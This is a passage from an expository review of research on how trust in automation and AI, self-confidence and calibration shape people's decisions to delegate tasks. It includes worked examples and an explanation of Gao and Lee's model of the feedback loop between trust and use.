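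Self-confidence was more informative than trust here. It was highest among students who never used the alert, lower among those who used it once and lowest among those who used it both times. Trust was lower among students who never used the alert, but did not differ between the other two groups. This fits the conclusion of Chong and colleagues better than that of Biswas and colleagues. However, Patton collected the ratings after the block that students had chosen, to avoid prompting them to think about trust. Students who had just dispatched a series of trucks unaided could have gained confidence from doing so.

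Students who first did the job by hand were more likely to choose the alert later than those who began with it. The average gap between trust and self-confidence was almost identical in the two groups, so it can't explain the difference. Patton suggests that students who began without the alert noticed more clearly how much it helped.

Her second experiment varied the difficulty of the task that the automation itself helped with. Fifty people watched ships moving on a screen and tried to pick out one hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20. They were right 26 percent of the time alone and 43 percent with an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. They used the aid on 52 percent of trials with 5 ships and 63 percent of trials with 20. But use did not differ significantly across all four levels, and choosing afterwards to compare the two extremes makes a chance finding more likely. People who did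 badly on their own were no more likely to use the aid than people who did well.

In that experiment, the gap correlated only slightly more strongly with use of the aid (0.27) than trust alone did (0.25), and neither correlation was statistically significant with so few people. Patton's third experiment changed how difficult people thought the task was without changing the task itself. She found that use depended on how demanding they thought the work was, as well as on changes in the gap.

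### Professionals working with an AI agent

Most of these tasks last seconds, but many people now hand much longer jobs to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals spend half an hour on a data-science exercise that a large American software company had used in hiring. They included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, and all used the same coding agent.

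Participants had to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up a measure of leaving from certain columns and then used the same columns to predict it. The resulting model was more than 90 percent accurate, but that accuracy was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who managed to train a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

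Experts were more likely than novices to break the job into parts, question assumptions and direct the agent. Novices more often left important decisions to the agent and then struggled to judge the result. People who delegated more finished more of the exercise but were more likely to submit an invalid solution.

The experts behaved as we would expect if confidence in one's own ability reduces delegation. But expertise is different from self-confidence, and an expert may keep a task because she can see that the agent is getting it wrong, which would lower her trust, or because she knows which parts are worth her time. The study cannot separate these explanations, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

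By contrast, participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and engaged, were more satisfied, and found the work less taxing, but independent ratings of their work were no higher. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed.

### Whether stated trust predicts use

That mismatch between what people say and what they do is common. Patton reviewed studies that had measured both stated trust and the use of automation, and found an average correlation of about 0.15, which would mean that trust accounts for only about 2 percent of the differences in use. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Three of the negative correlations came from Lee and Moray's 1992 article on the pasteurization plant, where operators who reported more trust used the automation slightly less.

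A rule based on trust could still hold, because most of these correlations compare different people, and one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. The time-series model of the plant instead tracked each operator from trial to trial and allowed for individual bias. An operator may well use a controller less after her trust in it falls, even if a colleague who gives it lower ratings uses it all day. The average also includes studies in which people responded to alarms that were always on, rather than choosing whether to turn a system on.

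*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, found no link. Seventeen military aviators did four five-minute simulations. In each, they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and answer communications at the same time. They could automate any of these tasks whenever they liked, and on-screen prompts sometimes suggested doing so.

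Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust automation nor their trust after each simulation predicted how much they used it. Whether the automation was 70 or 90 percent reliable made no difference either. Their use depended on the task. They turned on the automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high.

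Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust. The aviators also answered the trust questionnaire only once per simulation but decided about each job separately, so someone who trusted the tracking and not the communications would have had to average the two. The researchers did not measure self-confidence, so the results do not test the effect of the gap between trust and self-confidence. They are still a good reason not to predict behaviour from a trust questionnaire alone.

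### What is lost by subtracting one rating from the other

When researchers measure both trust and self-confidence but keep only the difference, any link between that difference and delegation could come entirely from one of the two ratings. In Patton's second experiment, the difference had a correlation of 0.27 with delegation, but trust alone did almost as well, so a reader who saw only the 0.27 might credit the comparison between trust and self-confidence for what trust mostly predicted by itself.

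Subtracting one rating from the other also adds noise. Suppose that each rating has a variance of 100, of which 20 is random error, and that the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is then 100 + 100 − (2 × 50), or 100. The error variances add up to 40, so error makes up 40 percent of the variance in the difference, compared with 20 percent in each rating. This share grows as the ratings become more correlated, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that an AI that displays its confidence can make them more correlated.

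The subtraction also makes sense only if a point means the same on both scales. Biswas and colleagues asked "How likely do you think AI is to answer correctly on the next trial?" and "How confident are you in your ability to complete this task correctly?" The first question is about a probability, but participants could interpret the second as being about either a probability or a feeling. Someone who answers 70 to both may not mean that she and the AI are equally good, so a gap of zero may not be the point at which she is indifferent.

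Researchers can avoid most of this by keeping the two ratings separate, as Biswas and colleagues did, which also lets them test whether the ratings carry equal weight. Subtracting one rating from the other treats someone who rates the AI at 90 and herself at 80 the same as someone who rates the AI at 30 and herself at 20. The study's estimates suggest that if the less trusting person had a 50 percent chance of delegating, the other's chance would differ by only about 6 percentage points. Subtracting therefore loses little accuracy in predicting delegation on short tasks with feedback.

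### Other reasons to delegate

The aviators' choices suggest that workload and the kind of job can matter whatever people believe about accuracy. Effort probably matters as well. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, people with the same belief in the AI had more than twice the odds of delegating a travel plan as a grammar question. Planning a trip around several constraints takes more work than judging a sentence. (The model behind that figure left out self-confidence, so people may also have felt less able to plan the trip.)

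Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 things an AI agent might do for them, from booking travel to supporting them in distress. People wanted more automation where they trusted the agent more, expected to save money or had already used AI for that purpose. They wanted less where they thought it would take away personal fulfilment. Privacy concerns varied widely between areas of life, but did not predict how much automation people wanted once the researchers controlled for other factors.

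Many respondents were happy for an agent to do most of a task but wanted to make the final decision themselves. This may be partly because they felt responsible for the outcome, a feeling Lewandowsky and colleagues thought was stronger when people work with a machine. Asking only whether someone delegates misses this distinction, since a person can hand over all of the work and still keep the authority to decide. The survey also recorded preferences for imagined situations, and people may act differently when doing real work, as the example of the professionals with the coding agent suggests.

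Enjoyment is particularly easy to confuse with self-confidence, because people often enjoy what they are good at. A bookkeeper who likes working out foreign tax codes may rate her own skill highly and handle those invoices herself, but she might do so even if she thought the software was better at them. The model of Biswas and colleagues has no measure of enjoyment, so her choice would count as an effect of self-confidence.

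## When people misjudge themselves or the machine

People may keep a task because they enjoy it or delegate it because they are busy, and either choice can be reasonable even if it leads to a few more mistakes. We can judge the choice on accuracy alone if we assume that both options take the same time and effort and that every mistake does equal harm. Delegating is then better when the machine is actually more accurate than the person.

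People rarely know exactly how accurate they or the system are, so they rely on what they believe. Suppose a user answers 70 percent of questions correctly but thinks she gets 85 percent right. The system gets 80 percent right, and she knows this. Because she rates herself 5 points above the system, she answers the questions herself and scores 10 points lower than she would have by delegating them.

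She would lose the same 10 points if she judged herself correctly but thought the system was right only 60 percent of the time. Her choice would look the same from outside, but she would need to see her own results to correct the first mistake and the system's results to correct the second.

As with the veteran bookkeeper, a misjudgement does harm only if it makes the user wrong about whether she or the system is more accurate. She then loses accuracy equal to the true difference between them, which can't be larger than her error in estimating that difference. In the example, she misjudged the difference by 15 points and lost 10. People whose accuracy is close to the system's are therefore the most likely to choose wrongly, but each wrong choice reduces their accuracy only slightly.

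### Why average accuracy is not enough

That example treats all questions alike. Suppose instead that half are easy and half are hard. Another user gets 95 percent of the easy ones right and 55 percent of the hard ones, while the system gets 80 percent of each kind right.

| Who answers | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| User answers everything | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| System answers everything | 80% | 80% | 80% |
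| User takes the easy cases, system the hard ones | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

If this user compares only her average of 75 percent with the machine's 80 percent, she will delegate everything and get 80 percent right. She could get 87.5 percent right by delegating only the hard cases, but she can't identify those from her average. She needs to know whether her chance of answering each question correctly is 95 percent or 55 percent.

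She doesn't have to sort the cases perfectly. Suppose she correctly recognises a share q of the easy cases and the same share of the hard ones, keeping those she thinks are easy and delegating the rest. The average accuracy is then

67.5 + 20q percent

If she sorts at random, q is 0.5 and the average is 77.5 percent, which is worse than delegating everything. Choosing case by case is better than delegating everything only if she sorts more than 62.5 percent of cases correctly. So someone who is poor at telling which questions she will get wrong does better to delegate them all, at least when the system is better on average.

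### Recognition, appraisal and action errors

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) names three causes of wrong choices. In a recognition error, a person doesn't realise that she can do the task either by hand or with the machine. In an appraisal error, she knows about both options but misjudges how good one or both are. In an action error, she picks the option she expects to turn out worse.

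The user who thought she was right 85 percent of the time made an appraisal error. She would have made a recognition error if she had not known that the system could answer her questions. If she had believed the system was more accurate than she was and still answered them herself for no good reason, that would have been an action error. Her reason matters because Beck and colleagues describe the options by their utilities, meaning their overall value to the person. Someone who gives up a little accuracy to do work she enjoys has not necessarily made a mistake.

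To separate appraisal errors from action errors, researchers have to ask people what they believe as well as observe what they choose. Recognition errors rarely occur in most experiments because participants learn at the start that they can use the machine, so researchers can learn little from these experiments about how common such errors are in the workplace.

Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) found that people preferred relying on themselves to relying on automation that performed identically. That preference does not reduce accuracy when the two are equally good, but it would if the automation were slightly better. It could mean either that people overrated their own performance or that they liked being in control. Operators in the pasteurization plant, however, leaned towards automatic control.

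### Overestimating one's own performance

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overestimate their own performance ignore good advice from an AI. They gave 249 people logic problems, each with a short passage and four possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. Each participant did two batches of six problems, and the AI was right on four in each batch.

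After each batch, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were correct. In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent among people who estimated their score correctly. The overestimators got 45 percent of their final answers right, compared with 61 percent among the accurate estimators. They would have got 67 percent right by copying the AI every time.

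He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to too little reliance on the AI, but their measure of overestimation makes this hard to establish. Suppose two people each think they got four problems right. One accepts the AI's correct advice and scores four, while the other rejects it and scores two. Only the second counts as an overestimator, although both had the same opinion of themselves. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, so it can make someone count as an overestimator even if their self-confidence had no effect on their choices.

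The same problem affects the finding that 73 percent of the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their scores, compared with 11 percent of the highest-scoring quarter. He and colleagues interpret this as the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their competence. Some of this pattern must come from luck, because a person who expects to get four of six problems right but has bad luck will both score low and overestimate their score. People were also estimating their scores on answers they gave after seeing the AI's advice, which might have raised their confidence.

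Measuring self-confidence before the advice would avoid much of this. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Schaffer and others that came closer, in which people played a game with an intelligent assistant. Players who said they knew the task well relied less on the assistant, even though they reported more trust in it. This fits the idea that people compare the machine with themselves, but people who feel familiar with a task don't necessarily overestimate their skill at it.

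### Choosing which cases to delegate

People have a harder job when they must decide case by case whether to delegate. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) reports two preregistered experiments on this with 902 people. Participants sorted photographs of everyday objects and animals into categories. For each photograph, they could choose one of ten categories, each illustrated with 13 example pictures, or leave the choice to an AI.

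In another condition, the AI chose which photographs to pass to a person. People and the AI together did better than the AI alone, even when the people were not very good at the task. When people chose what to delegate, the two together did no better than the AI alone.

Fügener and colleagues attribute the failure to poor metaknowledge, the ability to judge what one does and doesn't know. Participants showed little or no bias against using the AI. When the researchers taught them a good rule for delegating, they followed it consistently, but their results improved only slightly. In Beck and colleagues' terms, participants made appraisal errors rather than action errors, because they acted sensibly on wrong beliefs about which photographs they could classify.

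The AI had an advantage in choosing which photographs to pass on, largely separate from its skill at recognising animals. It gave every category a score that could serve as an estimate of its chance of being right, so it could pass on the photographs it was most likely to get wrong. A person has only a feeling of certainty, and may be sure of a wrong answer or doubt a correct one.

Participants learned to do the task when certain of the answer and to delegate when uncertain. To choose well when uncertain, people also need some idea of how good the machine is. Fügener and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that if a person can't do a task, delegating it can't make the result worse, however poor the other party is. That is true when the person would certainly be wrong, but the user in the earlier example still gets 55 percent of the hard cases right despite being uncertain about them.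 If the system got only 40 percent of those cases right, delegating them would lower her accuracy on them by 15 percentage points.

The main experiments gave participants no feedback on their answers. Fügener and colleagues argue that feedback is often unavailable or impractical in real work, for example when people make predictions about the distant future. Workers in such jobs have few chances to find out that their sense of certainty is unreliable.

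### Who gains from an AI's help

If good choices depend on knowing one's own ability, people who judge themselves accurately should gain more from an AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested this with 732 Americans in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024). Participants estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 face photographs was over 21. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, while the other 239 always worked alone.

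Caplin and colleagues used the photographs that participants judged without help to measure ability and calibration. Ability was the share of faces a participant correctly placed above or below age 21. Calibration depended on the difference between average confidence and ability, so someone who was 80 percent confident on average but right 70 percent of the time was off by 10 percentage points. Almost four in five participants were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

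The AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a base of 65.5 percent. People with low ability gained more, as expected, since they had more mistakes to correct. But among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. People whose calibration was one standard deviation better, roughly the typical difference between a participant and the average, gained about 1.4 points more. For people with low ability but good calibration, the estimated gain was nearly 10 points.

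Better calibration hardly predicted accuracy among people who never saw the AI's estimates, which suggests it was not just a sign of skill that the ability score missed. The pattern of mistakes also fits the explanation that people misjudged themselves. Less confident people were at a greater disadvantage on photographs where the AI was wrong, and more confident people on photographs where it was right.

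Despite the average gain, 68 percent of participants who saw the AI's estimates did worse than if they had always followed them. The AI would have ranked in the top 6 percent of people working alone. The researchers told participants that the AI's estimates were well calibrated, and that it was better than the average person but worse than the best, so anyone who believed they were among the best had a reason to overrule it. Many of these mistakes may have come from overconfidence combined with not knowing how few people could beat the AI.

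Caplin and colleagues also estimated how much people's accuracy would differ if everyone were perfectly calibrated. The gap in predicted accuracy between the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.84 points without the AI, 3.86 with it, and an estimated 2.30 with both the AI and perfect calibration. The last figure assumes that better calibration causes people to gain more from the AI. The researchers assigned access to the AI at random, but they could not assign calibration, and people who judge themselves well may differ in other ways that help them use advice.

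### Do the results hold for radiologists?

Professionals might know their own limits better than people guessing ages from photographs, a task that takes no training. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) repeated the analysis using data from an earlier experiment in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Martin compared their diagnoses with the average judgement of five expert radiologists.

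The AI helped the radiologists far less than it had helped with the faces, with average accuracy rising only half a percentage point, from 90.1 to 90.6 percent. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 points (p = 0.026). That is about a third of the figure for faces, but almost as large as the radiologists' average gain.

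People who were less accurate without assistance also tended to gain more, and this link was about twice as strong once Martin accounted for calibration. Without calibration in the model, the link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), so an analysis of skill alone can miss part of the pattern.

The evidence on calibration is fragile, however. When Martin analysed the three experimental designs separately, calibration was significant only in the one where radiologists saw the AI's predictions while reading the same X-rays a second time. In that design, seeing the case again could account for some of the improvement. The result for all three designs together was also just short of significance when every radiologist counted equally (p = 0.054). Martin was also one of the researchers on the original study, so no independent group has yet repeated the finding.

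The result also depended on how Martin measured calibration. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a radiologist is 90 percent confident in half of her diagnoses and gets 60 percent of those right. She is 60 percent confident in the other half and gets 80 percent of those right. Her average confidence is 75 percent and her average accuracy is 70 percent, so she seems to be 5 points off. But she is overconfident by 30 points in the first half and underconfident by 20 in the second, an average error of 25 points. When Martin compared confidence with accuracy separately within ten bands of confidence, the link between calibration and gains from the AI was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

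Neither measure fully reflects how well someone chooses which cases to delegate. The user who gets 95 percent of easy cases right and 55 percent of hard ones could report 75 percent confidence in every answer. She would be perfectly calibrated on both measures, because she is right 75 percent of the time overall, but her confidence would not help her tell easy cases from hard ones. To choose well in individual cases, she also needs to be more confident when she is more likely to be right.

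### Can people learn to judge themselves better?

He and colleagues tried to correct people's views of their own performance with a short tutorial. Between the two batches of problems, half of the participants worked through four more problems and saw the correct answers, with explanations of any wrong choices. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four, so the tutorial also showed that the AI could make mistakes.

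Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in estimating their score fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. The share of correct answers rose from 46 to 51 percent among those who had first overestimated themselves, which was not statistically significant, and fell from 73 to 55 percent among those who had underestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators became overconfident after learning they were better than they had thought, or that seeing the AI's mistakes made them less willing to take its advice.

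Luck could produce much the same pattern even if the tutorial had no effect. People who do unusually well on six problems are more likely to have underestimated their score, and they will probably do less well on the next six, while people who do unusually badly will probably improve. Estimates selected because they were wrong the first time also tend to be closer the second time. The before-and-after comparisons had no matching group of misjudgers who skipped the tutorial, so they cannot separate its effect from chance.

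Comparing everyone who was assigned the tutorial with everyone who was not avoids this problem. In the second batch, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how they relied on the AI. He and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold than usual because they were testing four hypotheses, and a few of the differences in reliance came close to the usual threshold or passed it. The tutorial may have had some effect, but there is no good evidence that it improved people's decisions overall.

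Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's confidence in individual answers. In three studies, participants read short profiles that included a person's age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 50 to 100 percent.

In the first study, 94 people predicted incomes, saw an AI's suggestions and then gave final answers. People whose confidence matched their accuracy less well (measured in bands) tended to make more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was right (correlation 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). This doesn't show that poor calibration caused the mistakes, because someone who is bad at predicting incomes can be overconfident and also make more mistakes whatever the AI suggests.

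The second study, which involved 241 people and no AI, tested three ways of improving calibration against a control group. People in one group had to say which details favoured the opposite prediction and why their own might be wrong. Those in another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, and the researchers later converted the coins into a small bonus. The third group first made 20 practice predictions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They then saw a summary comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

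Considering the opposite and practising with feedback both improved calibration, but betting did not. Participants found considering the opposite more mentally demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs. People who most need such training may therefore be unlikely to ask for it.

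In their third study, Ma and colleagues tested whether the practice with feedback improved decisions made with an AI. They gave it to 57 people and not to 60 others. Everyone made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases. It was right in nine of the ten where its confidence was high and six of the ten where its confidence was low.

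The people who had practised were better calibrated than the other group. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with the more confident of the two, which is a sensible way to decide each case if both are well calibrated. They made fewer wrong final decisions when the AI was right, and their final accuracy was higher. But they did no better when the AI was wrong, and they were not significantly more accurate on the cases where they had first disagreed with it.

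Those disagreements are the best test of whether people chose better between their own predictions and the AI's, so the gain in final accuracy probably came mostly from another source. People who had practised were already more accurate before they saw the AI's suggestions. Their first predictions were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI, and seeing its suggestions did not improve their accuracy significantly. Twenty practice cases with correct answers may simply have taught them to predict incomes. To find out whether the feedback on confidence added anything, researchers would have to give another group the same cases and answers without that feedback.

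Following the more confident party also had a drawback. People who had practised made fewer errors than the untrained group when the AI was confidently right or unsure and wrong, but more when it was confidently wrong or unsure and right. The AI's confidence was misleading in one of these last two ways in 7 of the 20 cases, even though it was well calibrated overall. A well-calibrated AI that is 60 percent confident should still be right six times in ten, so even a good rule for using confidence will sometimes lead people to reject a correct answer.

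Researchers disagree about how much training can help. Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. Fügener and colleagues cite research suggesting that training barely improves metaknowledge and that experts can have less of it than novices. Both could be right if it is easier to teach people that they are generally too confident than to teach them which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

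Another approach is to have the system estimate when its user is likely to be right. Ma and colleagues describe earlier work in which a system made this estimate for each case and adjusted what it displayed accordingly. Some users doubted the system's estimates of their ability, which made the approach less effective.

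## How a small difference in initial trust can grow

Lee and See argue that experience can fail to correct these misjudgements when people see a machine's work only if they use it. When people see the work whether or not they use the machine, someone who thinks too little of it should think better of it after seeing it do good work, and two people with slightly different first impressions should end up with much the same opinion.

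Suppose two operators, Ruth and Joan, work at the same plant. Ruth trusts the automatic controller slightly more than she trusts herself, and Joan trusts it slightly less than she trusts herself. Ruth switches the controller on, sees it run the plant well and trusts it more. Joan works by hand, so she learns nothing about the controller. A month later, Ruth trusts it a great deal and Joan still has her original doubts, although they began with almost the same opinion of it.

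Lee and See describe this as a loop, in which trust affects use, and use provides the evidence on which later trust depends. They proposed it as a possible reason why operators differ so much in how far they trust automation, but the nearest evidence they cite concerns a different situation. Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998) found that when automation was unreliable at first and then improved, people went on trusting it less and using it less. The loop could explain this, since people who have stopped using a system don't see it improve. But people who learn slowly would also take time to respond to an improvement, even if they watched the system continuously.

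Lee and See also write that the trust of someone like Joan "might decline". The reason is not obvious, since she doesn't see how the controller performs. She might hear about its faults from colleagues. Or she might get better at running the plant by hand and become more self-confident, which would make her less likely to use the controller even if her opinion of it stayed the same.

### An abrupt choice and hidden evidence

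Ruth and Joan continue to choose different modes of control for two reasons, neither of which would be enough by itself. The first is that operators in the pasteurization plant tended to use automatic control for all of a trial or none of it, so a small difference in the gap between trust and self-confidence could lead one person to use only automatic control and another to use only manual.

The other is that the evidence each woman gets about the controller depends on how much she uses it. If a display showed Joan what the controller would have done while she worked by hand, she would see much the same evidence as Ruth, and her trust would rise too. And if Ruth used the controller for 52 percent of each shift and Joan for 48 percent, both would see a lot of what it does, and their small initial difference in trust would soon stop mattering.

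Gao and Lee call evidence mode-dependent if it appears in only one mode of control, and mode-independent if it appears in both. For example, an air traffic controller gets mode-independent evidence about a radar, because she can see how well it is working even when she does not act on what it shows. Evidence about a photocopier's automatic sorter is mode-dependent, because people can't tell how well it works until someone uses it. Lee and See expect machines that gather information to differ in this way from machines that carry out actions, since people can usually watch an information-gathering machine without relying on it.

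How people encounter an automated system matters, as does the type of system. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the feedback always included the AI's answer, so participants got evidence about the AI whether or not they delegated, but their evidence about themselves depended on whether they delegated.

### Gao and Lee's equations

Gao and Lee built a computational model of the loop. They started from decision field theory, which describes how a person deliberates over a single choice. The person's attention moves between possible outcomes while their preference builds up, and they decide once it passes a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory to a series of choices, in which each choice affects what the person sees next.

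The model starts with the person's beliefs about how capable the machine is and how capable she is. When she can see the machine's performance, her belief moves part of the way towards its actual capability:

belief now = previous belief + (1/b1) × (actual capability − previous belief)

The number b1 is at least 1 and describes how poorly the display conveys performance. If b1 is 1, the person takes in the true capability in one step. If it is 10, she covers a tenth of the distance each time. When she can't see the machine's performance, a different equation applies:

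belief now = previous belief + (1/b0) × (initial belief − previous belief)

Here the belief drifts back to its initial value. The belief returns at once if b0 is 1 and hardly moves if b0 is very large. Both equations also apply to her belief about herself, with her own capability in place of the machine's.

Trust and self-confidence then follow the two beliefs with some delay:

trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × belief about the machine + noise

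self-confidence now = (1 − s) × previous self-confidence + s × belief about oneself + noise

A smaller s means more inertia. The noise stands for everything else that affects trust and self-confidence, such as shifts in attention. The model's preference for automatic control equals trust minus self-confidence (the gap).

Finally, there is a threshold, θ. Someone working by hand switches to the machine when the gap rises above θ, and someone using the machine switches to manual control when the gap falls below −θ. Between those values, neither switches.

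### Ruth and Joan in numbers

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the controller's capability is 0.8, and that Ruth and Joan each have a capability of 0.6 by hand and know it. Ruth's initial trust in the controller and her initial belief about its capability are both 0.62, while Joan's are both 0.58. Suppose also that b1 is 2, s is 0.5, and there is no noise, and that each woman first uses the controller if her gap is positive and works by hand if it is negative. Ruth's gap is 0.02, so she uses the controller. Joan's is −0.02, so she works by hand.

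After one step, Ruth's belief has moved halfway from 0.62 to 0.8, reaching 0.71. Her trust has moved halfway from 0.62 to 0.71, reaching 0.665. Joan's belief does not change, because it can only move towards its initial value and is already there. Her results by hand match what she expected, so her self-confidence does not change either.

| Step | Ruth's trust | Joan's trust, controller hidden | Joan's trust, controller visible |
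|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.580 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.710 | 0.580 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.580 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.766 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.580 | 0.776 |

With the controller hidden, the difference in trust between Ruth and Joan grows from 0.04 to 0.20 in five steps and ends at 0.22. Ruth ends up with an accurate view of the controller, while Joan's view stays as wrong as it was at the start. Everything Joan has seen agrees with what she believes, so she has made no error of reasoning.

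In the last column, Joan can watch the controller's performance while she works by hand, and the difference in trust shrinks at every step. By step three her gap is 0.131, enough for her to switch to the controller if the threshold is 0.1.

Watching would not always change her habits, however. Without noise, her gap can never rise above 0.2, because that is the true difference between the controller and herself. If her threshold were 0.27, the value Gao and Lee used in their simulations, she would come to trust the controller as much as Ruth does but still work by hand, because that is what she was used to.

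### How well the model fitted See's operators

Gao and Lee tested the model on See's orange juice experiment, which had 24 participants. Its four conditions combined two orders of faults with two kinds of sound, either a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant or noise unrelated to it. The researchers simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared how the simulated and real operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. The model accounted for 74, 77, 77 and 79 percent of the variance in the four conditions.

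The fit is close, but Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings by searching for values that fitted these same data. They acknowledge that a good fit is not sufficient evidence for a model and that theirs needs testing on other tasks. They also gave the model the timing and size of every fault, so some of its success comes from the unsurprising fact that operators moved away from whichever kind of control was failing.

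Changing one setting at a time shows more clearly which parts of the model the data support. In the condition with the 79 percent fit, removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6 percent, and raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced the fit to 4 percent. Assuming that operators could barely perceive changes in capability (b1 = 100) reduced the fit to 35 percent, but removing the delay between belief and trust (s = 1) reduced it only to 77 percent. The data therefore strongly support a moderate threshold but provide little evidence for or against the delay.

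See's experiment did not test what happens when evidence about the automation is hidden. Every trial began under automatic control, and the automation's capability stayed the same throughout a trial, so operators always had a chance to see how it was doing. Gao and Lee therefore treated evidence about the automation as mode-independent. Because nobody in the experiment was in Joan's position, a good fit to the data cannot confirm that people in her position stay there.

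In a separate simulation, Gao and Lee gave their model a machine that was better than manual control except during a fault. They compared a version that operators could always observe with one they could observe only while using it. The two versions produced the same behaviour until the fault ended. Afterwards, operators who could always observe the machine returned to it sooner.

The equations from the example show why. Suppose Ruth's trust has reached 0.8 when a fault cuts the controller's capability to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, she switches to manual control after three steps, when her trust is 0.39. An engineer then repairs the controller. If she can see it working, her trust is back to 0.71 after four more steps, and she switches it on again. If she can't, and her belief stays where it was when she switched to manual, her trust keeps falling without new evidence, to about 0.28, because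 it is still adjusting to the belief she formed during the fault.

Gao and Lee suggest that the growth of small differences in initial trust may explain conflicting results in earlier studies. Lee and Moray found that trust did not fully recover after the automation improved, while participants in studies by Riley and by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh returned to automation without delay. The studies also differed in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

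The outcome also depends on b0, which sets how fast a belief drifts back toward its initial value when the person has nothing to observe. If Ruth's initial belief had been 0.8 and b0 were 1, she would forget the fault as soon as she stopped watching, and would soon use the controller again. Someone with a low initial belief would drift back to distrust, whatever she had seen in between. In the model, initial trust can therefore affect choices long after the first one. But changing b0 improved the fit by 5 percentage points in one condition and not at all in the other three, so there is almost no evidence about how people's beliefs drift.

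### How much the first choice owes to initial trust

In the example, Ruth and Joan make opposite first choices because the rule has a sharp cutoff. Gao and Lee also fitted the S-shaped curve from the pasteurization experiments to the behaviour of their simulated operators. The fitted curve has a steepness of 5.13 and is centred at a gap of −0.09. On this curve, the chance of automatic control rises from about 36 percent at a gap of −0.2 to about 82 percent at +0.2.

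That is a large change, but the gap has to move by 0.4 to produce it, and Ruth and Joan differ by only 0.04. If we read the curve as the chance of choosing the controller first, Ruth's chance is 64 percent and Joan's is 59 percent. Most of the time they would make the same choice, and when they differed, Joan would sometimes be the one who used the controller.

Suppose a hundred people like Ruth and a hundred like Joan all stick with their first choice. In each group, those who chose the controller come to trust it at 0.8, and the rest keep their initial trust. Average trust rises from 0.62 to about 0.73 among the people like Ruth, and from 0.58 to about 0.71 among the people like Joan. The gap between the averages shrinks, even though each group has split into people who trust the controller a great deal and people who still doubt it.

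So a slight difference in initial trust can have a large effect on two particular people but only a small effect on a group's average. When the gap is close to zero, which side of the split a person ends up on depends mostly on chance. An experiment that compared only the averages of two groups would find that the initial difference had faded, and would miss the split inside each group.

### People who never work by hand

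The same thing can happen with self-confidence. Suppose a bookkeeper would sort 80 percent of invoices correctly but believes she would sort only 60 percent correctly. She has software that she correctly expects to get 70 percent right, so she uses it, and every batch confirms her opinion of it. Because she never sorts a batch herself, she never learns that she would do better. As long as this continues, ten fewer invoices in every hundred are sorted correctly than if she did the work herself.

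Gao and Lee compared the effects of the two kinds of doubt in the condition described above. With an initial belief of 1 in both the automation and the operator, the simulation gave a fit of 77 percent. Lowering the initial belief in the automation to 0.2 only reduced the fit to 75 percent. When they instead lowered the operators' initial belief in themselves to 0.2, the fit dropped to 29 percent.

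The difference comes from what each simulated operator could see. Every trial began under automatic control, so operators who doubted the automation soon saw that it worked. Those who doubted themselves could correct that belief only by working by hand, which they had little reason to do. With self-confidence at 0.2 and a threshold of 0.27, their trust in the automation would have to fall below −0.07 before they switched to manual control. If capability can't be negative, only noise could make them switch, even if the automation failed completely.

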